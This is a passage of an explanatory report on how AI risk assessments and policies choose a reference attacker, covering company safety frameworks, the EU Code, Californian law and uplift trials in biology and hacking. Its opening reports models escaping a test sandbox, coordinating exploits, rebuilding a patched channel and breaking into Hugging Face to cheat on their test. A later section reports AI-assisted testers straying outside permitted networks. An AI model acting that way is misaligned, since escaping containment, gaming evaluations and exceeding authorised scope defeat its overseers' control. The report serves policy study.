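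A well-meaning deployer can cause harm even if nobody steals anything. The intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026 came from OpenAI's models, which were taking an internal test of their hacking ability. OpenAI disclosed that the models had escaped their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face's systems, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. According to a timeline cited by CSIS, models in training had used shared infrastructure as a channel to coordinate exploits weeks earlier. OpenAI fixed the immediate vulnerabilities and resumed training. Within days the models had recreated the channel, and they later used it in the intrusion.

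An assessor who considered only malicious actors would have missed this risk, because none were involved. One who examined OpenAI's ability to contain its own models might have caught it. Any assessment, even a worst-case one, should therefore consider the deploying actor's competence. But skill and money are poor evidence of that competence, since OpenAI had far more of both than most organisations that run AI models.

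### A small firm with many customers

Suppose four people run a company whose app drafts emails, using a model they license from a large developer. They have 200,000 customers, little money and no wish to hurt anyone. A bank runs the same model for 50,000 vetted employees. The bank has far more computing power, money and skilled engineers, so the strong form ranks it as the riskier deployer.

That ranking is probably backwards. If one customer in 10,000 is a fraudster, the small firm is helping 20 of them, each with their own skills and list of victims. A developer could also easily exploit the strong form by selling only through small, well-meaning firms, which would lower its measured risk even if the same people ended up using the model. Counting every customer as a deploying actor would solve this, but it would mean adopting the weak form.

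The strong form works better as a guide to duties. The four people can't retrain the model, but they can check accounts, limit how many emails each customer sends and report abuse. The U.S. AI Safety Institute divides the work in roughly this way. Cloud companies help protect the weights, platforms that host models set terms of service and monitor for misuse, and firms that build products on a model manage the risks of their own deployments, starting from what the developer tells them. So a regulator could estimate the risk from the app's most dangerous plausible customers while asking the firm to do only what it can. If too much risk remained, the regulator could turn to the developer, which can change the model or stop supplying it.

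### Checking settings instead of intentions

Both forms rely on judging what people intend, which others can't observe directly. Intentions can also change when an employee becomes angry or a company gets a new owner. The model may also affect people's intentions. The U.S. AI Safety Institute includes motivation among the barriers that a model can lower, because the model's help might make a complex attack seem manageable and reduce the need for collaborators. European privacy regulators are also wary of relying on motive.

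The best reply is that an assessor can often check the setting instead. An auditor can find out who has an account, what each account allows, whether anyone can copy the weights, whether the server connects to the internet and whether somebody reads the logs. The Institute asks developers to consider how a planned deployment would change the number of people with access and their level of access. It also suggests hiring security testers to try to break in. The hospital can then show that 40 named people can use the model and that none of them can download it, without having to prove that its doctors are good people.

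Records of use also provide some evidence of intent. Narayanan and Kapoor point out in *AI safety is not a model property* that an investigator reviewing an account can look at hundreds of requests together, while a model must respond to each one as it arrives. If an attack follows, the investigator can see what the requests were for. They thought reviewing accounts was much easier than building safety into the model, but said in 2024 that companies had released too little information for anyone to know how well it worked.

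Checks on settings can go out of date as quickly as judgements about intentions. An administrator might connect the server to the internet the day after an audit, so auditors have to keep checking. Checks can also miss unknown flaws. OpenAI had isolated its test environment, but its models got out through a previously unknown vulnerability that an auditor with a checklist would probably not have found. If a developer publishes a model's weights, an auditor can't rely on settings at all, because everyone who downloads the model chooses their own.

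## Which actors current laws and company policies name

In late 2026, the rules for the most advanced AI models mix the two definitions. Company policies usually base their biological threshold on a fairly weak attacker, such as a science graduate trying to make a known pathogen. Their testers then try to get as much out of the model as a much stronger attacker would. Companies consider who will actually have access only when they decide whether their safeguards are good enough for a release. Most laws describe the harm and leave companies to choose the attacker.

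### A novice with a science degree

Companies agree most about biological weapons. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, by the industry body Frontier Model Forum, compares the policies of six member companies as of May 2025. It finds slight variations on a single threshold, which it calls "non-expert uplift". A model reaches this threshold when it significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with the other resources they could use.

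The six companies defined a non-expert differently. Amazon's was anyone without expertise in the subject, while OpenAI's had a basic technical background in a relevant field. Anthropic's had a basic science or engineering background, plus funding and up to a year to work. The extra time and money make a threshold easier to reach, because the attacker can repeat failed experiments and ask the model what went wrong.

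Microsoft defined its "high" and "critical" risk levels by more than one kind of attacker, pairing less skilled attackers with known weapons and more skilled attackers with new ones. A model reached the "high" level if it gave meaningful help to someone with a science degree who was making a known weapon, or to someone with a doctorate who was making a new one. It reached the "critical" level if the model made it much easier for a low-skilled attacker to produce a known weapon, or helped an expert make a highly dangerous new one.

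The Forum reported that companies fully agreed only on the need to measure how much a model helps low-skilled attackers, though several also had thresholds for experts. The Forum wants companies to use the shared threshold mainly to decide whether to assess a model further or add safeguards, because information alone may not be enough to make a weapon.

### Four current policies

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) still have a version of this threshold. Anthropic's policy took effect in July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the current version on 2 December. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* considers a wider range of attackers. According to Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), the framework applies to both open and closed models.

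| Company | Attackers considered for biological weapons | Harm | How safeguards count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree; separately, a well-resourced team | Catastrophic damage from a chemical or biological weapon | After the threshold, in an estimate of the remaining risk |
| OpenAI | A novice with a basic relevant technical background; separately, an expert | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | After the threshold, in the decision to release |
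| Google | Actors with low to medium resources | Additional expected harm at a "severe" scale | After the threshold, in an estimate of residual risk |
| Meta | States and non-state groups, with high or low skill | A catastrophic outcome | Meta tests models before and after adding them |

Some companies have changed which attackers their thresholds name since the Forum's comparison. Google's threshold concerned an actor with low resources in May 2025, and it now includes those with medium resources too. Anthropic's upper threshold moved in the other direction, from moderately resourced state programmes in 2025 to a team that might have millions of dollars and the help of recent doctoral graduates from leading universities. Such a team could use the model in place of one of the few hundred specialists able to design a new weapon.

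Anthropic says it is focusing on teams that attackers could realistically assemble. A well-funded team that lacks one rare expert has a lot to gain from a model, unlike the state programme in the earlier worked example.

Meta's previous policy, the *Frontier AI Framework*, set thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. Meta now considers whether a model would "substantially contribute" to one. A model that gave an attacker a lot of help, but help also available elsewhere, might have passed the old test but would probably fail the new one.

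### Thresholds without an attacker

Companies are vaguer about who would use a model for cyberattacks. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" level if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or find and exploit useful vulnerabilities automatically. The threshold doesn't specify who is directing the model, the gap that *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* identified. Google's threshold covers help with high-impact attacks and also doesn't specify the attacker. Anthropic's policy has no separate cyber threshold.

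OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published in May to explain to regulators how the company meets Californian and European rules, partly fills this gap. The second of its three cyber tiers repeats most of the "High" wording but adds that the help goes to "small organizations". The document also sets a much lower bar for harm, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. If a small gang used a model to kill 200 people, the harm would meet this definition but not the one in the *Preparedness Framework*.

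OpenAI's highest cyber level, "Critical", requires hardly any skill from the attacker. A model reaches it by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or by carrying out a new type of attack when given only a broad goal. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026) that it could not rule out this level for Astra, a model it had not yet released. It responded by tightening security around the model, monitoring it during training and testing, and pausing internal work that did not yet meet the stricter controls.

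Once a model can do all the work of an attack, the attacker's own skill barely affects the risk estimate. The number of people who want to attack and their chances of getting access matter far more. A threshold for such a model can therefore leave out the attacker without losing much, but the company still has to consider attackers when it decides whether to release the model.

Thresholds for automated AI research use an unusual reference actor, the developer's own staff. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" level if it helps as much as giving each OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. A model reaches one of Google's thresholds if it can do the work of any Google team focused on improving AI capabilities, at about the same cost. Anthropic considers whether its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

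Of the four policies, this comes closest to the strong form of the actor-relative view, which considers only the deploying actor. Google justifies it by saying it doesn't expect other groups to put much more effort into AI research than Google does. If so, the deploying actor is close to the worst plausible actor, so the two definitions give about the same answer. The argument would be weaker for a company with a small research team, because a larger rival might achieve more with the same model.

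Even here, the companies consider outsiders when they choose security measures. Google recommends strong security for models that can automate its research, because a thief with enough computing power might use a stolen one to build something much more dangerous. Anthropic recommends that developers also guard against malicious insiders, including the chief executive.

### Why testers imitate a stronger attacker

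A company can set its threshold by a novice's abilities and still test the model as a more skilled user would use it. OpenAI's testers use the most capable settings, the best available supporting software and a version of the model that almost never refuses. They try to match the high end of what they expect attackers to achieve, and may fine-tune the model if OpenAI plans to release its weights. OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on the model's abilities, since people may find better methods later.

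Google also gives its testers extra computing power and tools, and says that outsiders may put much more effort into drawing out a model's abilities (elicitation) than Google puts into assessing it. In 2024 Anthropic dropped a fixed rule about how much computing power to use for elicitation and decided instead to match the effort it expected from potential adversaries. These practices are common but not universal. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a tally by the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists elicitation in seven company policies, though at least twelve companies had policies.

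A novice threshold can be consistent with expert testing, because the threshold describes the person who carries out the attack, while the test also allows for help from whoever prepared the model. A novice probably couldn't build the supporting software or remove the model's refusals, but may not need to. One skilled person can publish a way around the safeguards, or an altered copy of an open-weight model, and thousands of unskilled people can then use it.

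OpenAI's tests are supposed to show what "the adversary contemplated by our threat model" could get from the model. For known biological weapons, that adversary is a novice. A tester who took this literally might stop at what a novice could manage alone, but OpenAI chose to test a version that hardly ever refuses, which suggests a more demanding test.

Testing a model without refusals can overstate the risk from a hosted service, where most users will never get that version. Companies correct for this in a second step. Google first estimates the inherent risk and then the residual risk with safeguards in place. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it releases a model at the "High" level. Anthropic publishes reports on the risk that remains after its safeguards.

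### Approved users and thieves

Companies start to consider a model's approved users in the second step of the assessment. OpenAI can argue that a release is safe because of "trust-based access", meaning that the people who get the model won't use it in a way that risks severe harm. Google considers the size of a deployment and accepts that a small private deployment may be much less risky than a public one. It may skip its usual capability assessment for a release to a few trusted testers if its internal reviewers find the remaining risk acceptable. Anthropic exempts some trusted users from its filters.

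So the company could give the hospital from the earlier example a model that it would not offer to the public. It would use the same estimate of the model's abilities in both decisions, but would count the hospital's vetted staff in the hospital's favour. This is the weak form of the actor-relative view, provided that the company also considers who might steal the model or misuse an approved account.

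The person who might steal a model is often different from the attacker described in the threshold. For a model that could help people with basic technical backgrounds make known weapons, Anthropic recommends precautions against opportunistic theft. In May 2025 it decided that its security standard at this level did not need to protect against sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that the danger came from many people getting an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak, a method that reliably gets round a model's safeguards, was more likely to cause this than theft.

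Anthropic recommends much stronger protection for models that could help a well-resourced team design new weapons. It recommends roughly the fourth of five security levels from RAND, an American research organisation, which ranks defences by the strength of the attackers they should stop. Anthropic says the level needed depends on the "strongest and most plausible threat actors", which is nearly the worst-case-actor definition. But this is a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't promise to follow it if other companies don't.

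Anthropic's worst-case approach has one exception. AI developers bound by the same credible safety regime don't have to treat one another as threats to their model weights. This applies even to a competitor skilled enough to steal a model, because its safety obligations would make it less dangerous if it had the model.

Google recommends weaker security for its biological threshold, partly because it considers the low- and medium-resourced actors who would gain most from the model unlikely to be capable of a serious attempt to steal it. But a skilled criminal group could steal the weights and sell or publish them, allowing those actors to use the model. Google's security level partly covers this possibility by including extra measures against insiders and well-resourced attackers outside government. The stated reason still seems too narrow, because it assumes that the thief and the eventual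 user are the same person.

### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". Developers can show that they comply by following the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Signatories must assess four types of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

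The Code covers several kinds of actor rather than choosing one reference actor. Its description of weapons risks includes making attacks easier for people who couldn't carry them out before, which mainly concerns novices, and making attacks more harmful, which also concerns experts and states. Companies then write their own scenarios and divide the risks into tiers. OpenAI puts minor help to experts in its lowest tier for weapons and meaningful help to novices in the second.

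The Code's appendix on model evaluations requires signatories to at least match the elicitation abilities of the misuse actors relevant to each scenario. On its own, this rule would give companies a reason to assume weak attackers, because a company whose scenario involved an unskilled person working alone could comply with a fairly simple test.

The same appendix also requires signatories to use state-of-the-art elicitation that minimises the risk of underestimating the model's capabilities, whoever the attacker in the scenario is, and to test the model with the kinds of tools it is likely to have in use. Like the company policies, the Code therefore combines a scenario that depends on the actor with a test that is closer to the worst case.

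Under the Code, a company counts its safeguards when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It must also specify which thieves its security is meant to stop, including insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state. The regulator can therefore see which actors the company chose.

### A Chinese framework

The *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* takes more account of the setting. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, first published it in July 2025 as voluntary guidance for developers. The framework rates three things together: the deployment environment (including where the model runs and what it can affect), the threat source (which can be a malicious person or the model itself) and the enabling capability (what the model can do to bring about the harm).

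The combined rating puts a model in one of three zones. In the green zone, developers can deploy it with routine monitoring. In the yellow zone they need stronger safeguards and tighter control over deployment, and in the red zone they should suspend deployment or development.

A company using this method could put the hospital's copy in the green zone and the downloadable version of the same model in the red one. That is the weak form of the actor-relative view. The method usefully makes the company state its assumptions about attackers and settings, but someone would have to redo the assessment whenever the server or the list of users changed.

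### State laws and proposals in Congress

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, defines catastrophic risk by the harm and by what the model does. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must do one of several things, such as give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or evade the control of its developer or user.

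SB 53 does not specify who receives the "expert-level" assistance, so the definition could cover a novice who gets an expert's advice or an expert who gets a second opinion. The definition also excludes some information that is already public, which affects the baseline more than the choice of actor.

The definition is narrower for cyberattacks, which it covers only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. A criminal gang that closely directed a model to attack ten times as many companies would probably fall outside this part of the definition. This gap is significant if people direct many of the AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC reported.

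SB 53 leaves most of the details to the companies. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, set thresholds and use safeguards. The law does not set a maximum level of risk, so a company can use a novice as its reference actor if it explains its approach.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, with an agreement to amend it to be closer to California's SB 53. The act is due to take effect in January 2027. Like SB 53, it relies mainly on large developers publishing their safety plans and reporting serious incidents, so it also lets companies choose which attackers to consider.

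Proposals in Congress could give more of this choice to the government. *The strongest AI bills yet*, a December 2026 article in the publication Transformer, describes three, none of which is law. The revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act would each set up evaluations and a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before an advanced model is released. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would also put government evaluators inside AI companies.

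A regulator with these powers would have to decide how strong an attacker to assume, a choice that companies now make for themselves. None of the three proposals would override stronger state laws, so companies could also face different state and federal definitions.

### Rules that depend on the company

Some rules treat the same model differently depending on who developed it, which can look like defining risk by the actor. SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heaviest duties, including publishing a framework, apply only if the developer and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The RAISE Act, as amended, uses a similar revenue test.

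Suppose two companies, one with $400 million in revenue and the other with $600 million, train equally capable models using the same amount of computing power. An attacker would get the same help from either model, but only the larger company would have to publish a framework, because the legal duty depends on revenue and not on how dangerous the model is.

Such a test is reasonable because a large company can more easily pay for evaluations, and a regulator can supervise a few large companies more closely than hundreds of small ones. But the test can leave out a small developer's risky model, which may also be easier to steal because the developer has less money to spend on security.

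Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed going further in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Under entity-based regulation, rules would apply mainly because of a characteristic of the company, such as spending $1 billion a year on AI research and development, rather than because a particular model passed a threshold. They argued that the computing power used in training is an increasingly poor guide to a model's abilities, and that many of the risks come from how a company conducts its research and uses its models internally.

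The argument for supervising the company is strongest where the developer's own work creates the danger. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face did so during an internal test, so a rule that applied only at release would have taken effect too late. Supervising the company could cover its test environments, its security and its staff's access to unreleased models.

Entity-based regulation is less helpful against misuse by outsiders. A regulator can't learn from a company's $1 billion research budget whether its model would help a novice or an expert, or how many attackers could get access. The regulator would still need the company to estimate the risk from particular attackers. A spending test would also miss a small company that adapted someone else's open-weight model into a hacking tool, even if criminals around the world used it.

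## How much AI help differs between novices, experts and states

Most company policies describe their biological threshold in terms of a novice. This simplification would be harmless if a model helped everyone equally, because a company could then test whoever was easiest to recruit. In trials so far, AI has helped novices a great deal with written and computer-based biology but much less with laboratory work. It has also helped experienced security testers get much further into a network. But few trials have given novices and experts the same task, and no published trial seems to have included a state weapons programme, so comparisons between the groups depend partly on inference.

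### How an uplift study works

An uplift study compares people who have an AI model with similar people who don't. Researchers assign volunteers at random to two groups, so the groups should differ in skill and motivation only by chance, and give both groups the same task. The control group usually has ordinary internet access with AI tools blocked, while the other group also has the model. Ideally, a grader who doesn't know which group produced each result then scores it against a standard fixed in advance, such as whether a written plan would work.

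Researchers report the effect of AI help in several ways that are easy to confuse. Suppose 10% of the control group succeed and 20% of the AI group do. The AI group's success rate is ten percentage points higher than the control group's, and twice as high. Its odds of success (successes divided by failures) are 2.25 times as high, at 1 to 4 compared with 1 to 9.

Chance also affects the result, so researchers usually give a 95% confidence interval, the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. If that range includes zero, the study has a null result. A null result rules out only the effects outside the interval, and a small study's interval can include a large increase. For example, if none of 20 novices succeeds with a model's help, the true success rate could still be about 14%.

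Most early studies found no significant benefit from AI help. A review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), describes an OpenAI study of 100 people in which GPT-4 at most slightly improved the accuracy of answers about creating biological threats. It also describes a RAND exercise in which teams with an AI model did not write significantly more viable attack plans than teams with only the internet. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a 2024 Anthropic trial in which 30 experts got no significant help from Claude 3. All these studies used models far weaker than those of late 2026, so they are mainly of historical interest.

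### Novices in a laboratory

The largest trial of novices in a physical laboratory took place over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters turned off. Everyone worked without human guidance on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them. The Frontier Model Forum helped fund the trial but had no authority over its design.

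The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 participants with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the results are consistent with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to AI multiplying it by about 2.6.

Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

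The null result rules out very large effects. In the earlier bioterrorism estimate, Righetti, a senior author of the trial, assumed an elevenfold rise in science graduates' ability to make a virus. Mid-2025 models gave these participants nothing close to that increase, even though the trial's tasks were easier than a real project. Participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the steps separately instead of combining them into one process.

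AI did seem to help with parts of the work. The AI group had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the control group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates fell just short of statistical significance. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

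The participants' experiences suggest why the benefit was small. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and novices may not have known enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because watching a technique teaches more than reading about it.

A newer trial, reported in the AI company Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), tested planning without any laboratory work. Reflection gave 20 people with no science background five hours to plan how to recreate a dangerous virus. Ten used Beam, Reflection's new open-weight model, and ten used Kimi K3, an existing Chinese one. Seventeen of the 20 scored zero. One Kimi user scored 56, about 85% of the Kimi group's combined score.

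Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help. That fairly describes the typical participant, but risk depends heavily on unusual people such as the one who scored 56. With only ten people per model, the trial was too small to show how common such people are. It also had no group without AI, so it can't show whether that person would have done well anyway.

### Novices at a computer

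Novices have gained much more from AI in other written and computer-based work. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) studied whether novices could write feasible laboratory instructions for recreating a virus. Novices with AI had 4.7 times the odds of success of those with only the internet, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025).

Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* describes 4.7 times the odds of success as making success "almost five times more likely", which is close to correct only if success is rare without AI. If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean that 34% succeeded with AI, 3.4 times the rate without it. If half had succeeded, it would mean 82%, less than twice the rate without AI.

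Transformer also reports that AISI's internal studies found that novices with AI can succeed at hard laboratory tasks. This is compatible with Hong and colleagues' null result, because a few novices in both groups succeeded too. Showing that AI made the difference also requires counting how many people succeed without it.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) give the most precise estimate for novices in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. They tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems relevant to biosecurity, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without science backgrounds alternated between working with AI and without it. The other 47, who had science backgrounds and could program, worked on longer design and coding tasks, each with or without AI. The models were mostly from the first half of 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5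 Pro.

Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also outscored experts on three of the four problem sets for which the researchers had expert scores.

This comparison doesn't show that AI helps novices more than experts, because the experts had no AI. They also had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. A fair comparison would give both groups the same tasks and time, with and without AI.

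The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them, so those novices would often have done better by copying the models' answers. On tasks like these, the user's skill may matter little because the model can do nearly all the work. Skill matters more when the user has to handle equipment, notice that something has gone wrong or choose between plausible plans. With AI help, novices and experts may therefore perform about equally well at some stages of an attack and very differently at others.

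### Experts in biology

Recent evidence on biologists comes mostly from AI companies, which often ask experts to rate a model instead of comparing experts who use it with a control group. In Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, a safety report published with the model, biology experts gave it a median uplift score of two on a scale from zero to four. A two means that the model saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. Two chemistry experts found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, but a third expert gave it zero. No expert rated it as equal to a world-leading specialist.

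These ratings are weaker evidence than a randomised trial, because each expert has to guess how well they would have done without the model. The three chemists also disagreed, which shows how much a result can depend on whom a company asks. Anthropic used the ratings to help argue that Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare specialists needed to design a new weapon.

In a separate Anthropic exercise, five teams, each with biologists and skilled AI users, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Two teams included plant disease specialists, and the other three included general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell which plans were theirs, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure.

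The result suggests that AI can help a trained biologist do work from a neighbouring field, which matters for a team that lacks one rare specialist. It is weaker evidence about people without scientific training, since even the generalists had doctorates. All five teams used AI, so the exercise can't show how large the gap would have been without it. Seven of the nine participants who gave a rating thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

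Experts may have another advantage on long projects. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 sometimes presented guesses as facts, including figures wrong by a factor of ten. Users who knew how to challenge the model were more likely to catch its errors, while others carried them into their plans. Anthropic's science fellows, who tried to design a harmful agent, produced plans that reviewers rated as only marginally feasible. A novice's whole plan could therefore fail because of an error that would delay an expert by an afternoon.

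### Security professionals

The best recent trial with experienced people, *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), recruited 40 penetration testers, who break into computer systems, with permission, to find weaknesses. The researchers paired the testers by experience and randomly chose one from each pair to use DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash through Claude Code, a tool for running AI agents. Everyone had eight hours to test an identical practice network.

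Testers with AI scored 66 points on average, compared with 27 for those without, and found about 15 weaknesses each, compared with about six. In 18 of the 20 pairs, the tester with AI did better on both measures. The difference was larger on the protected internal networks, where 13 of the 20 testers with AI found a weakness, compared with three of the 20 without it.

AI seems to have helped typical testers more than the very best. The median score was 56.5 with AI and 13 without it, but the highest score was 135 with AI and 158 without it. One exceptional person could explain the higher top score without AI, and Yu and colleagues don't report separate effects for more and less experienced testers. They also recruited no novices, so their results can't show whether a novice would have gained more.

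The testers' skill still mattered. When the researchers ran the same AI system once on its own, it scored 76, above the average score of people using it, but never reached the internal networks. It kept working on one target after progress had stalled. Some of the testers who got inside had told their AI to move on or to look again at something it had dismissed.

Helping skilled people can also increase accidental harm. None of the testers was trying to cause harm, but 15 of the 20 with AI tested machines or networks outside the permitted area, compared with two of the 20 without it. The AI group did so 505 times and the control group eight times, although four people accounted for most of the 505.

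### States and other large organisations

A trial with a few dozen volunteers can't reproduce the conditions of a state programme with its own laboratories, intelligence service and years of experience, so assessors have to rely on judgement. *Threat Models* (2024), by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities, separates increases in expertise from increases in scale, which can help organise that judgement.

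AI that adds expertise might let someone with technical skills but no hacking experience carry out a whole attack. It might also let a criminal organisation attack well-defended targets, or give a state novel methods. AI that adds scale would let the criminals send many more personalised phishing messages, or let the state run many more operations at once. A test that measures only success rates would miss this increase in scale.

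Anthropic wrote in its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced threat actors with biological weapons. Anthropic still judged that the model hadn't reached its threshold for new weapons, but called this much less clear than for earlier models. A model can therefore significantly help a capable group before it can replace the specialist that the group lacks.

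### Results that newer models may have overtaken

The null result from the laboratory is the most likely to be out of date. Participants used models from mid-2025 and could use GPT-5 only for about the last two weeks. Newer models might make fewer of the errors that held participants back, and people have also had more practice at using AI. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the trial as an estimate of the worst case.

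But higher test scores don't prove that novices would now succeed in a laboratory. The models in that trial already did well on biology tests, yet gave users only modest help. In Reflection's comparison of 13 open models, all scored at least 48% on a test of practical knowledge about human pathogens, where 31% is enough to beat the median expert. A new laboratory trial would be much better evidence than another such test.

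Written protocols show some improvement. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview includes a virology protocol trial in which no participant produced a complete protocol. *Section 2*, an online summary of the results, says participants using Mythos Preview made 4.3 critical errors on average. Users of Claude Opus 4.6 made 6.6 and users of the older Opus 4.5 made 5.6, so errors did not always fall with newer models.

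In cybersecurity, models working alone have improved quickly. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on tests that use real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges and from 17% to 39% on hard ones, although neither model solved any in the most difficult group. The AI system that failed to reach the internal networks in Yu and colleagues' trial used a different model, so the strongest models may not fail in the same way.

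The positive results could go out of date too. In Zhang and colleagues' study, about 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. Companies have since tightened some safeguards, so a novice might now get less help from a public service, even if the underlying model could offer more.

### Many novices or a few experts

People who think companies should concentrate on novices usually point out that novices far outnumber experts. Suppose one person in a million would try to kill a huge number of people if they could. That would be 300 people among 300 million Americans. Among the 200,000 Americans with doctorates in biology, it would be 0.2, so probably none. To add as much risk through experts as through novices, a model would have to raise each expert's chance of success by 1,500 times as many percentage points as each novice's.

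The ratio is smaller for the science graduates named in company thresholds. Righetti's population figures give about 130 graduates for each laboratory biologist.

People who would rather test experts first are more concerned with timing. An expert may lack only one or two of the skills that an attack requires, and a model can supply those skills long before it could guide a novice through the whole process. If a company waits for a novice trial to show an effect, the model may already have been helping experts for some time.

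An invented example shows how both arguments can be right. Suppose an attack has ten steps. Each expert can do nine of them and each novice can do two, and the steps they can't do are spread evenly across the ten. A person can complete the attack only if the model can do every step that they can't. The last column assumes 0.2 experts and 300 novices who want to attack.

| Steps the model can do | Experts able to finish | Novices able to finish | Attackers able to finish |
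|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | None |
| 5 | 50% | 0% | 0.1 experts |
| 8 | 80% | 2% | 0.16 experts and 7 novices |
| 9 | 90% | 20% | 0.18 experts and 60 novices |

A trial that counted only completed attacks would show no uplift for novices until the model could do eight steps. A trial with experts would show uplift much earlier. But once even 2% of novices can finish an attack, those novices outnumber the capable experts by about 40 to one. Expert trials are therefore better for early warning, but estimates of total harm should give more weight to novices.

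Hong and colleagues' results somewhat resemble the early rows of the table, because people with AI got further through the steps but didn't finish more often. The results do not yet show that novices will soon succeed, because some steps may require hands-on practice, and a better model might not help much with those.

Researchers running novice trials would also struggle to detect the point at which novices become dangerous. If none of the 77 people with AI had finished the core tasks, the true success rate could still have been nearly 4%. At that rate, about 11 of 300 would-be attackers could complete them. To rule out a success rate of one in a thousand, a company would need about 3,000 participants, and all of them would have to fail.

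The assumption that experts and novices are equally likely to attack may also be wrong. People with graduate degrees led the biological weapons programme of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, and a senior researcher at a US Army laboratory probably carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks. These cases are too few to give a reliable rate, but they make the figure of 0.2 experts less reassuring. An expert might also cause more deaths per successful attack.

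### Adding up risk across attackers

An assessor can combine novices, experts and states in one estimate by adding up the harm from each group, as in the earlier formula. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* takes a similar approach to nine types of cyberattack, with attackers ranging from amateurs to states. The researchers start from a baseline with little or no AI use, then estimate how the number of attackers, their attempts, their success rate and the damage would change as models scored higher on hacking tests.

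The best AI systems available in 2025 increased the estimated harm in seven of the nine scenarios. No single factor explained most of the increase across the scenarios, so a trial that measured only success rates would have missed much of it. Because the scenarios also showed no consistent pattern between low-level and high-level attackers, a company couldn't rely on one reference actor for all cyberattacks.

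These results depend on a lot of guesswork. Nine human experts gave estimates for only one scenario, in two rounds with a discussion in between. To cover the scenarios at scale, the researchers had language models play the part of experts, and one human expert checked the models' estimates for implausible values. The researchers advise against using the exact figures to make decisions.

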